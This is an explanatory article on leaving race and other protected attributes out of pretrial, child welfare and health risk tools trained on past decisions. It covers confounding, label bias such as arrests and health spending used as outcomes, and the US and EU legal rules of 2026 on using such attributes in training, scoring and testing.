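# Excluding protected attributes from risk tools trained on past decisions

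## Background: risk scores, protected attributes and data made by past decisions

A risk tool is a statistical model that scores a person or case for the chance of a bad outcome, to inform a decision. Judges consult these scores when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, child welfare agencies when deciding which reports of abuse to investigate, and lenders when deciding who gets a loan. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 count in which over 60% of the US population lived in places whose courts used risk tools for pretrial decisions.

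A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that law or ethics forbids using as a basis for a given decision. Agencies usually leave these attributes out of their risk tools. But the tools are trained on records of past cases, and someone made a decision in each of those cases. For example, a judge released or jailed the defendant, or a hotline worker investigated or dismissed the report. These decisions determined which outcomes anyone could observe, and sometimes changed the outcomes. If race influenced the decisions, the recorded outcomes may depend on race too, and deleting the race column does not remove that dependence.

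### Two tools and how they work

The simpler example is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which estimates how likely a defendant released before trial is to miss a court hearing, be arrested again, or be arrested for a new violent offence. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed it from roughly 750,000 cases in about 300 jurisdictions, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which helps courts adopt the tool. Researchers searched those records for the facts that best predicted each event. The tool uses nine such facts about the defendant's age, current charge, criminal record and past court appearances.

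Four of them determine the score for missed hearings: a pending charge at the time of arrest, any prior conviction, a failure to appear in the past two years, and an older failure to appear. Each carries a fixed number of points, as APPR's *How the PSA Works* explains, and a published table converts the total to a scale from 1 to 6. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted the PSA statewide. The judge always makes the final decision.

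Child welfare hotlines need to sift far more information, more quickly. Agencies across the United States receive over 4.1 million calls about abuse and neglect a year, according to *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019). In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners have had a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them since August 2016. In *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues describe how they built the second version. They started with 451 variables for each child, drawn from child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health and birth records, to predict whether a court would order the child's removal from home within two years. They fitted a LASSO regression, which discards weak predictors by setting their weights to zero, to 32,224 past records, which left 126 variables. They held back another 13,577 records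 for testing. Each score covers five per cent of the records, so a score of 20 marks the five per cent with the highest predicted risk.

In Allegheny County, a risk score of 18 or more in a household with a child under 16 sets the default to "investigate", but supervisors may override the default and regularly do (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the workers attended to very high and very low scores, disregarded those in the middle, and were unlikely to change a decision to match the score. Human judgement therefore continues to shape the records after a tool is introduced, and the next version of the tool will be trained on those records.

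### Three places where the attribute can appear

A claim that a tool "excludes race" can mean different things. The developers may have removed race from the training data. They may have kept it in the training data but designed the tool to score new defendants without it. Or the agency may have left race out of the data used to test the finished tool, in which case nobody can check directly whether the scores work equally well for different racial groups.

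An agency can make each of these choices separately. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) gives the example of Pennsylvania's sentencing commission, which found that race and county predicted reoffending. The commission controlled for both when it used the training data to estimate the effects of the other factors, then left both off its proposed scale.

Common terms blur this distinction. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, define "fairness under unawareness" as the intentional exclusion of demographic information from "the decision-making or modeling process". That definition covers both a tool whose developers never used race and one that was developed using race but runs without it, although the two can give the same person different scores.

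Testing a risk tool for bias generally requires data on the protected attribute. California's Senate Bill 36, as quoted by Los Angeles County (2021), defines validation of a pretrial tool to include a check for bias by gender, race or ethnicity. PRA's *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) validates the PSA on 4,570 cases in South Dakota. It includes models of missed hearings and new arrests by race and by gender, although the PSA uses neither attribute as an input.

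Such tests rely on a few standard measures:

- **Calibration:** among people with the same score, the outcome occurs at the rate the score implies, whatever their group.
- **True positive rate:** of the people who go on to have the outcome, the share whom the tool labels high risk.
- **False positive rate:** of the people who do not have the outcome, the share whom the tool labels high risk.

A tool can look fair on one measure and unfair on another. The best-known dispute, recounted by Yang and Dobbie, concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool for sentencing and parole. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica criticised the tool's false positives, reporting that Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to receive a higher-risk label and then not reoffend. The developer, Northpointe, and several academics answered that the scores were calibrated, meaning that Black and white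 defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates.

### Race as an input: a survey of eight tools

Risk tools normally exclude race at scoring time. Yang and Dobbie surveyed eight of the most common predictive tools in US criminal justice, from police patrols to parole, and found that none takes race as an input. The tools differ in how they treat facts that correlate with race.

| Tool | Decision | Race | Education | Employment | Past crime |
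|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PredPol | Policing | Left out | Left out | Left out | Used |
| Strategic Subject List (Chicago) | Policing | Left out | Left out | Left out | Used |
| Public Safety Assessment | Pretrial | Left out | Left out | Left out | Used |
| Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument | Pretrial | Left out | Left out | Used | Used |
| Virginia Nonviolent Risk Assessment (before 2012) | Sentencing | Left out | Left out | Used | Used |
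| COMPAS | Sentencing, parole | Left out | Used | Used | Used |
| Level of Service Inventory–Revised | Sentencing, parole | Left out | Used | Used | Used |
| Salient Factor Score | Parole | Left out | Left out | Left out | Used |

Sex gets less uniform treatment: COMPAS uses it and Chicago's list does not.

Developers have given different reasons for omitting race. Virginia's sentencing commission found race highly predictive of reoffending but judged that it was "standing in" for things that are hard to measure, such as economic deprivation and poor schools. The commission accepted some loss of accuracy, and the creators of the Salient Factor Score accepted a similar loss. Arnold Ventures maintained that the PSA lost no accuracy, because research had shown that race and gender were not the best predictors of pretrial risk.

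Allegheny County, whose tool is not one of the eight, also reported that including race did not improve accuracy. But in *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services acknowledges that race remains a factor in the sense that other predictors, such as criminal justice history, correlate with it, possibly because of institutional bias.

### Outcomes under decisions that nobody took

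A judge deciding whether to release a defendant needs to know whether the defendant would miss a hearing if released. Statisticians call this a potential outcome, meaning the outcome a case would have under a given decision, whether or not anyone makes that decision. Each defendant has one potential outcome under release and another under detention, and the record can contain only the one for the decision the judge made.

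Selective labels are outcomes recorded only for cases that received a certain decision. A court can record a missed hearing only for a defendant whom a judge released, and a lender can record repayment only for a loan it approved. In Allegheny, Vaithianathan and colleagues extracted 82,211 records of children named in hotline reports between 2010 and 2014, but built the model from the 45,801 in which screeners had ordered an investigation. For the other 36,410, nobody observed what an investigation at that point would have led to.

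Decisions can also change the outcome itself. An investigation may bring help that keeps a family together, or uncover facts that lead to a child's removal. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* makes this point about hotline tools, which usually predict a repeat report or a foster placement. An estimate of how likely a child is to be removed is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the family will be investigated.

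Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021), in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*, supply a compact notation for the problem:

- **V**, the allowed inputs: the features the tool may use when it scores a new case.
- **Z**, the excluded attributes: features in the historical data that the tool may not use when it scores a new case.
- **A**, the past decision, with a small **a** for the particular decision under study, such as release.
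- **Y**, the recorded outcome, and **Y^a**, the potential outcome under decision a.

The quantity a tool ought to estimate is then

ν(v) = E[Y^a | V = v],

the average potential outcome under decision a among all cases whose allowed inputs equal v. For a yes-or-no outcome this average is a probability. The word "all" matters here, because the average has to include cases that in fact received some other decision.

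The propensity, π(v, z) = P(A = a | V = v, Z = z), is the probability that past decision-makers gave the decision under study to a case with given V and Z. Suppose that, among defendants with identical PSA factors, judges released 80% of the white defendants and 60% of the Black defendants. If release is the decision and race is the only excluded attribute, the propensities are 0.8 and 0.6.

An analyst has to make three assumptions to learn about Y^a from historical records. The simplest is consistency, which means that if a case received decision a, its recorded outcome is Y^a.

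Training ignorability is more demanding. It requires that past decisions were unrelated to the potential outcome, given V and Z (Y^a ⊥ A | V, Z). This means that among cases with the same recorded information, whatever led a screener to choose one over another had no bearing on how the case would turn out. The assumption fails if the screener heard fear in a caller's voice, acted on it, and did not record it.

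Positivity requires that every kind of case had some chance of receiving the decision under study, so π(V, Z) must never fall below some small positive number ε. This condition can fail when the law mandates a decision. Allegheny County, for example, must immediately investigate any allegation that meets the state's criteria for child protective services, so its records contain no information about what happens when a screener dismisses such a report.

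When all three hold, cases that received decision a can stand in for cases that did not but have the same values of V and Z. The analyst can then estimate the average potential outcome for each combination of values, μ(v, z) = E[Y^a | V = v, Z = z], from recorded outcomes alone.

### Runtime confounding

The finished tool, however, can use only V. Runtime confounding occurs when the training data hold everything that drove both decisions and outcomes, but the tool may not use all of it when scoring. In the notation of Coston and colleagues, training ignorability holds given V and Z, but Y^a and A remain related given V alone.

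Z causes confounding only if it is related to both the decision and the potential outcome among cases with the same V. Race would cause no confounding if judges treated Black and white defendants differently but race was unrelated to missed hearings among defendants with the same allowed inputs. It would also cause none if race predicted missed hearings but release rates did not differ by race among defendants with the same inputs.

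Coston and colleagues identify three usual reasons why a risk tool leaves out information that past decision-makers may have used. The first is timing. A hotline may record its calls, but existing case management software cannot run speech or language models while the screener is still deciding, so the score cannot include the content of the call. The second is a legal or ethical bar. Screeners may have relied on race implicitly, but the tool is not allowed to use it. The third is a demand for simple or interpretable models. A university that wants an interpretable tool for student advising may limit it to structured facts such as grades, although advisers also acted on what students told them in meetings.

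Pretrial tools can have the same problem because they use few factors. Besides the nine PSA factors, judges typically have information about the strength of the evidence and the defendant's family ties, employment, housing and mental health. If the historical data include this information, a nine-factor tool is subject to runtime confounding. If it came up only in the courtroom and went unrecorded, training ignorability fails, which is a harder problem.

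An ordinary modelling choice can have this effect, as in Allegheny County. Screeners there had often relied heavily on the nature of the allegation, but the first version of the tool did not use allegations as predictors. The developers added them in the second version. To the extent that allegations also bear on later removal, the first version omitted a confounder.

Race is a plausible confounder there as well. Before the tool was in use, screeners ordered investigations for Black children at higher rates than for white children. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services puts the gap at 10.6 percentage points among the highest-risk referrals. The gap does not prove that screeners acted on race, since the content of the calls may have differed too, but it is reason enough not to assume that past decisions were unrelated to race.

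Coston and colleagues observe that developers who are not allowed to use a feature at scoring time commonly drop it from training as well, and that this can bias the scores considerably when the feature is an important confounder.

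## Choosing what to predict and finding out how past decisions were made

Before choosing inputs, the developers of a risk tool have to specify the decision under which they want to predict risk. This is usually release for a pretrial tool and dismissing the call for a hotline tool, both of which are decisions not to intervene. Statisticians call such a decision the baseline and mark it with a zero, so the target is E[Y^0 | X], the average outcome that cases with features X would have without intervention.

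Developers more often estimate E[Y | X], the average recorded outcome among similar cases whatever anyone decided about them, according to Liu and colleagues. The two targets differ wherever past interventions changed the outcome. Suppose that decisions were unrelated to the potential outcomes among cases with the same X, and that someone intervened in a share p of those cases. Then

E[Y | X] = (1 − p) E[Y^0 | X] + p E[Y^1 | X],

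where Y^1 is the outcome with intervention. If interventions helped, the recorded average understates the baseline risk by p times the reduction they achieved. Take families with a 40% chance of a further abuse report if nobody investigates and a 10% chance if somebody does. If screeners used to investigate 80% of them, the recorded rate is 16%. A new screener who sees a score of 16% may well dismiss the call, and the family's risk is then 40%.

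The understatement can differ between groups that are equally at risk. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* shows this with 100,000 simulated cases in two groups, both with an average baseline risk of 40%. Intervention cut everyone's risk by 90%, but 71% of one group received it and 40% of the other. A model trained on recorded outcomes, with group membership as an input, would rate the first group as safer only because more of its members received the intervention.

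The same paper compared the two kinds of model on more than 30,000 hotline calls from Allegheny County, using another report within six months as the outcome. The model of recorded outcomes identified more high-risk cases among the calls that screeners had dismissed than among the children whom the authorities later placed outside the home. If screeners had used it to pick half of all calls for investigation, they would have dismissed calls about nearly half of the children later placed. With the model of risk under no investigation, that share would have been 27%. This comparison treats placement as a sign of real danger, so its reliability depends on the social workers' judgement. The model of recorded outcomes had looked better when the two were checked against recorded outcomes alone, because those outcomes reflected the same past help.

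Recorded outcomes can also overstate risk if people get more help in the future than they did in the past. Liu and colleagues cite Koepke and Robinson's term "zombie predictions" for pretrial scores based on data from before bail reforms and new support services. A tool that one county borrows from another can make the same error.

The decision a tool informs also limits which outcomes its developers can use. Allegheny County places children outside the home only after an investigation, so developers cannot use placement records to measure the risk to a child whose case the screener dismisses. A child can be reported again whether or not the case is investigated. The county's developers wanted to predict placement, so they had to estimate the risk of placement if the case is investigated.

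A high baseline risk does not mean intervening would help. To put a scarce programme where it will do the most good, an agency needs to estimate the reduction in risk, E[Y^0 − Y^1 | X], which may be largest for people at moderate risk. Liu and colleagues accept that an agency may have good reasons to serve the neediest first, but ask it to make this choice openly.

### A checklist for past decisions

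Analysts can use historical records to estimate the risk under a given decision only if people made that decision in certain ways. Much of the evidence about how people decided is not in the database.

| Question | Where to look | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | Statutes, manuals, staffing records, override logs | Offices, judges and years may have followed different rules |
| What did they see? | Interviews, observed decisions, a sample of complete case files | Anything that swayed them may also predict the outcome |
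| Did anyone record it? | A comparison of that list with the columns in the data | Analysts cannot adjust for what nobody recorded |
| Did the protected attribute affect the decision? | Decision rates by group among cases with the same allowed inputs | The attribute may be a confounder |
| Did some kinds of case never receive the decision? | Mandatory rules, and a count of cases with very low propensity | The records hold no outcomes for such cases |

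A protected attribute is a confounder only if it is related to outcomes as well as to decisions, so developers should make a second comparison. Among cases that received the decision under study, they should check whether outcomes differ by group when the allowed inputs are the same. In a small dataset, they may see no difference only because there are too few cases.

The answers bear on the three assumptions introduced earlier, which differ in how far anyone can check them.

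**Consistency** fails if one label in the data covers several different decisions. Liu and colleagues report that "supervised release" means electronic monitoring in Cook County, Illinois, while a pilot in Queens, New York, offered counsellors and social services. Consistency is also in doubt if the decision in one case affects the outcome in another. The Allegheny analysis dealt with one such risk by assigning the same decision to all children in a family. Analysts can find such problems by reading programme documents, but they cannot rule them out using outcome data.

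**Positivity** is the assumption developers can test most directly with data. They estimate each case's propensity, count the cases where it is close to zero, and repeat the count for each group. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* suggests removing these cases because a decision-maker who already knows what to do doesn't need a score. Removing them is reasonable where the law dictates the decision, but less so where decision-makers acted out of habit, because the agency may want the tool to help it reconsider that habit.

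**Training ignorability** cannot be tested. A test would have to compare how people who received the decision fared with how those who did not receive it would have fared under it, and nobody observed the second group's outcomes under that decision. Developers can instead ask past decision-makers what swayed them and check whether the data record it. An unrecorded influence on both decisions and outcomes refutes the assumption. If developers find none, they may still have missed one, and they can only estimate how much error it might cause.

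### Label bias in arrests and human judgements

Even if all three assumptions hold, the recorded outcome may be a poor measure of what the agency cares about. For example, courts want to prevent crime, but their tools usually predict arrest. Label bias is error in the recorded outcome that differs between groups.

Mayson (2019) explains in *Bias In, Bias Out* why it matters whether a tool predicts arrest or offending. Most crimes never lead to an arrest. In 2017, according to the FBI, police cleared 45.6% of reported violent offences and 17.6% of property offences by arrest. Black and white Americans use marijuana at about the same rate, but police have arrested Black people for it far more often. A Black defendant may therefore be more likely to be rearrested than a white defendant who is equally likely to offend, and a tool that predicts rearrest will then give the Black defendant a higher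 score.

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that COMPAS is unbiased as a measure of rearrest but biased as a measure of reoffending, and attributes the problem to the human decision to treat rearrest as reoffending. In the dispute over COMPAS, the developer's defence that the scores were calibrated rested on arrest records, so it does not establish that the scores were equally accurate about crime.

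Some measures of arrest may be less distorted than others. Mayson cites Skeem and Lowenkamp, who consider arrest for a violent offence to be free of racial skew in enforcement, though she takes no position on whether they are right. She favours predicting something closer to the harm itself, such as violent crime, but notes that serious crimes are hard to predict because they are rare. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission concluded that it could not forecast violence accurately enough to justify giving judges the scores. Mayson also notes that a narrower measure may still be skewed, for instance if white communities are less likely to report domestic violence when it happens.

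In child welfare, a developer might use "services offered" as a sign that a family was in need, but that label records a social worker's decision. If workers offered services more readily to some groups than to others with the same needs, a tool trained on the label will reproduce the pattern. Court-ordered removal also reflects a decision, and a repeat report depends on who notices a family and chooses to call. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) examines models trained on past human evaluations, such as hiring decisions, and finds that they can amplify the evaluators' bias as well as inherit it. It proposes basing predictions on expert-defined criteria related to the outcome of real interest.

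### Health spending as a measure of illness

The best-documented case of label bias comes from health care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial tool that selected patients for extra help with complex health needs. Tools of this type covered roughly 200 million people in the United States each year, by industry estimates. The researchers obtained the scores, inputs and later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015.

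The tool used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs. It did not use race. It was trained to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year, which the manufacturer treated as a measure of need. The hospital automatically identified patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

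Black and white patients with the same score from the tool went on to have almost the same spending. At the median score, it averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But Black patients were sicker at any given score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients, and they also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function. This was because Black patients generated $1,801 less in spending per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers pointed to other possible causes, including transport, work and childcare demands, mistrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors.

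The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained new models in the same way on different labels, again without race. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the label was total cost and 26.7% Black when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions label was less effective at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% under the cost label. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer then confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost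 and health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

A count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect label, because it includes only the conditions that doctors have diagnosed. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that poor care and barriers to access leave some groups underdiagnosed. If that was true of the Black patients in this study, the real gap in health was wider than the recorded one.

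### Why handling the attribute differently does not repair the label

Y* denotes the outcome of interest, such as offending, and Y denotes the recorded outcome, such as rearrest. A tool that accounts perfectly for past decisions and excluded attributes estimates E[Y^a | V]. Its error as an estimate of offending is E[Y^a − Y*^a | V], and accounting more carefully for past release decisions does not reduce that error.

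Arrest records alone cannot show how much of a racial gap in rearrests comes from differences in policing. Suppose that, among released defendants with the same allowed inputs, police rearrest 15% of the Black defendants and 10% of the white defendants. Perhaps 30% of both groups reoffended, and police caught half of the Black reoffenders but only a third of the white ones. Or perhaps police caught half of the reoffenders in both groups, and 30% of Black defendants reoffended compared with 20% of white defendants. The records would be the same in both cases, so a given method would produce the same scores, whether it includes race, deletes it or averages over it. Those scores cannot be correct about reoffending in both cases.

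Adding race as an input has uncertain effects for the same reason. Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, recalls that three past arrests there indicated a great deal about a white man but little about a Black man, because police constantly arrested Black men for trivial things. A model with access to race could give less weight to the Black man's arrests. But if it is trained to predict rearrest, its predictions will also reflect that police are more likely to arrest him again.

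Leaving out an input can sometimes reduce the harm. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that for models linear in an input, dropping it helps if, given the other inputs, it is correlated with the recorded outcome in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. For example, if two people have the same arrest record but one lives in a heavily policed area, that person probably committed fewer offences to build up the record, and so may be less likely to offend again, but is more likely to be arrested. Including the neighbourhood therefore makes the model better at predicting arrest but worse at predicting crime.

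A test of the idea used a released version of the Obermeyer data, which contains synthetic patients who resemble the real ones. Both models in the test predicted cost. One used all the available data, and the other used only current health, leaving out race, age, sex and past spending. At every programme size, selecting patients with the health-only model enrolled more people who went on to have at least three chronic conditions, and more Black patients.

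They could check this result because the data included a measure of health. For criminal justice, they had records of 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county but no record of actual offending, so they simulated it. Leaving out the neighbourhood helped under some assumptions about how it relates to crime and hurt under others. The effect of dropping an input therefore depends on facts that the records usually do not contain.

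Where a better label exists, using it is the more reliable remedy. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* asks developers of health tools whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome for a small sample if measuring it for everyone would cost too much. Liu and colleagues recommend checking whether conclusions hold across several imperfect outcomes, such as rearrest and missed hearings. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes how to compare candidate labels before building a full tool, though the comparison can only identify the best of those candidates. With data from 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, its method could identify which of three labels (total costs, avoidable costs or chronic conditions) would produce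 the least bias.

### Mayson's argument about prediction itself

Mayson concludes more broadly that all prediction assumes the future will resemble the past. If an event happened more often to Black people in the records, an accurate model will therefore forecast it more often for them. Removing race leaves most of this disparity in place, because whatever predicts the event will tend to correlate with race too. Removing enough inputs to eliminate the disparity also removes the tool's ability to predict.

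She argues that the right response to a disparity depends on its cause. If uneven policing has distorted the data, developers should choose a different outcome to predict, or make no prediction if no sound outcome exists. If the data are accurate and the groups really do differ, the disparity reflects segregation and poverty, and changing the model will not remove it. She wants the state to respond to high risk with support instead of detention where possible. Distorted data and real differences can be impossible to separate in practice, as the two histories of rearrest illustrate.

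Her argument applies less fully to disparities that past decisions created. If one group's recorded outcomes look better only because its members received more help, a model that predicts risk under a specified decision can correct for that help, provided the three assumptions hold.

Some critics conclude that courts should abandon risk tools. In August 2018 more than a hundred civil rights organisations jointly opposed their pretrial use. Mayson replies that judges would still predict, usually about the same events and from the same facts, such as criminal history. The judges' predictions would also carry past inequality forward, but less visibly and with their own biases added.

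The hospital study gives some evidence of how much human review corrects a tool's bias. Of the patients who entered the programme after doctors considered them, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 29.2%. The doctors were working with the tool's scores, so these figures do not show how they would have chosen without it. The study also shows a limit to Mayson's preference for support over detention. This programme offered only help, but the biased label still harmed sick Black patients by giving them scores too low for them to receive it.

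## Deciding where the attribute may be used: training, prediction and testing

Once developers know what they want to predict and how people made past decisions, they have to decide whether the protected attribute may appear in the training data, in the inputs for new cases, and in the test data. The law treats these uses differently, and much of that law changed in 2026.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

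US discrimination law recognises two main kinds of violation. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, such as giving women lower credit scores because they are women. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that harms one group more than others without good reason. A lender that requires a minimum income may reject more women than men without looking at sex. Deleting sex from a credit score's inputs prevents the most obvious form of disparate treatment, but it may not remove the disparate impact.

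Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, define proxy discrimination as a type of disparate impact in which a neutral input is useful to a firm at least partly because it stands in for a protected trait. They imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA variants, which strongly predict certain cancers. Members are relatively likely to have a family history of those cancers. If the model also had each applicant's genetic risk, group membership would probably stop predicting claims, so membership is a proxy for genetic information. Membership would probably still predict claims if race were added to the model, so it is not a proxy for race, even if the higher prices fall mainly on Black applicants.

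Prince and Schwarcz argue that a machine-learning model will use substitutes for a predictive trait excluded from its data, unless other data capture the same information more directly. If developers remove obvious substitutes such as zip codes, the model will rely on less obvious ones. This is a bigger concern for a tool with many inputs, like Allegheny County's, than for the PSA.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

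The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under federal employment and housing laws, but it has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which covers lending, allows them too. From 1977, regulators interpreted ECOA as allowing them. Under the effects test in Regulation B, which implements ECOA, a lender could be liable for a neutral practice with unequal effects unless the practice met a legitimate business need that could not reasonably be met as well by less unequal means.

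In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers Regulation B, told Congress in spring 2026 that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). In April 2026, the CFPB removed the effects test from the regulation, for reasons given in its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026).

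The legal argument is about wording. The Fair Housing Act forbids anyone to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and the Supreme Court has read that phrase as referring to effects. ECOA only forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other attributes. Opponents of the change can point out that the Fair Housing Act's section on property transactions doesn't mention effects either, yet the Court held in 2015 that this section also allows disparate-impact claims. The CFPB replies that neighbouring provisions show Congress had disparate impact in mind for housing, and that ECOA has nothing similar. Opponents also cite a 1976 Senate report that said courts were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices.

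The new rule took effect on 21 July 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations have sued to overturn it but did not ask the court to suspend it in the meantime, and both sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027. Lenders must follow the revised regulation unless the court sets it aside. They also remain subject to other federal and state laws that recognise disparate impact, including the Fair Housing Act for mortgages.

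Under the revised regulation, a neutral criterion is unlawful only if somebody designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disfavour a group. Prince and Schwarcz are most concerned about unintentional proxy discrimination. A lender would therefore not violate the regulation if its model used a substitute for race without anyone intending it.

Colorado has also retreated from its 2024 AI Act, which would have required the developers and users of high-risk systems to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. The AI company xAI sued to block the Act in April 2026, mainly on free speech grounds, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case with an equal protection challenge (Alston & Bird, 2026). The legislature replaced the Act before it took effect.

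DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the replacement, SB 26-189, applies from 1 January 2027 to automated tools that inform "consequential decisions", and drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law focuses on transparency, including explanations for consumers. Developers and users can still be liable under existing discrimination law, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that they cannot shift that responsibility to each other by contract.

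US developers therefore face less pressure to look for unequal effects than they did in 2024, but the restrictions on treating individuals differently by race have not loosened.

### Using the attribute to score new cases

The Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution binds government bodies, including courts and child welfare agencies. Judges uphold a government's use of race only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test known as strict scrutiny. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The case did not concern risk prediction, but the Court stressed that equal protection cannot mean one thing for one person and something else for another. A public agency would have great difficulty defending a tool that added points to a defendant's score for being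 Black. Even before the 2023 decision, *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* said the mainstream legal view was that direct use of race is probably unconstitutional.

Unequal effects alone do not violate the Equal Protection Clause. The Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that a plaintiff must show a discriminatory purpose. A pretrial tool that omits race can therefore give Black defendants higher scores on average without violating the Constitution, provided nobody designed it to do so.

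Courts are less strict about sex. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS at sentencing even though it used sex as an input, because including sex made the scores more accurate. The defendant had argued that using sex violated his right to due process, but he did not bring an equal protection claim.

In consumer lending, the revised Regulation B allows a statistically sound scoring system to use age, as long as it does not count old age against an applicant. The system may not use any other prohibited attribute as a variable. For-profit lenders may no longer use race or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes.

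EU law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that insurers could not charge men and women different premiums, even where sex predicted claims. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also prohibits organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age, unless an exception applies.

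### Using the attribute to test a tool

Some US laws, such as California's on pretrial tools, require developers to test for differences between groups. Regulation B gives lenders less freedom, barring them from obtaining some information about applicants, or from using it for any purpose except a "self-test" of their own compliance. They may not consider this information when evaluating an applicant's creditworthiness.

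During the 2026 rulemaking, some commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could use proxies to estimate the demographic make-up of their applicants and check for discrimination. The CFPB declined, saying that such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority over the other laws involved. It did not forbid the practice, but it was concerned that disparate-impact liability pushes lenders to analyse outcomes by group and then adjust their policies to even them out. A lender that tests its scores by race should therefore be able to explain clearly what it will do with the results.

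Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act created an exception for testing by allowing developers of high-risk systems to process special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that provision with a broader one, Article 4a. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The exception now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and the developers and users of other AI systems. As an example of harmful bias, the regulation's preamble cites risk-scoring tools for public permits and licences, which can prevent certain groups from accessing services.

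An organisation that relies on the exception has to meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- It limits reuse of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces identifying details with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and it documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
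- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- It records why the processing was strictly necessary.

The fourth condition could prevent an agency from giving ethnicity data to an outside auditor. The fifth makes it harder to repeat a test years later on the same people. The EU's data protection authorities had recommended tight limits of this kind in January 2026, saying that such processing should remain strictly necessary and clearly circumscribed, the National Law Review reports.

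Article 4a gives most organisations permission but imposes no duty on them. Developers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for bias, but the Omnibus postponed their deadlines to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A separate proposal to amend the GDPR still had to go through the EU's legislative process in July 2026 (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026).

### Using the attribute in training

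Using the attribute only in training, so that the finished tool scores new people without it, falls between these two cases. The rules described so far mostly cover what a decision-maker considers about an applicant or what a tester may examine, so developers have to work out how they apply to training.

For US lenders, the main obstacle is getting the data. If a lender may use applicants' race only for a self-test, it would struggle to justify using the same records to fit a new model. Even a lender that obtained the data lawfully would face uncertainty. The official commentary on Regulation B says that a scoring system may not use race "as a variable", but it does not specify whether this covers a variable that affects the fitting and is absent from the final formula.

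Public agencies often already have race data from court or welfare records, and Pennsylvania's sentencing commission has used such data in this way. For these agencies, the main legal question is whether the Equal Protection Clause allows this use.

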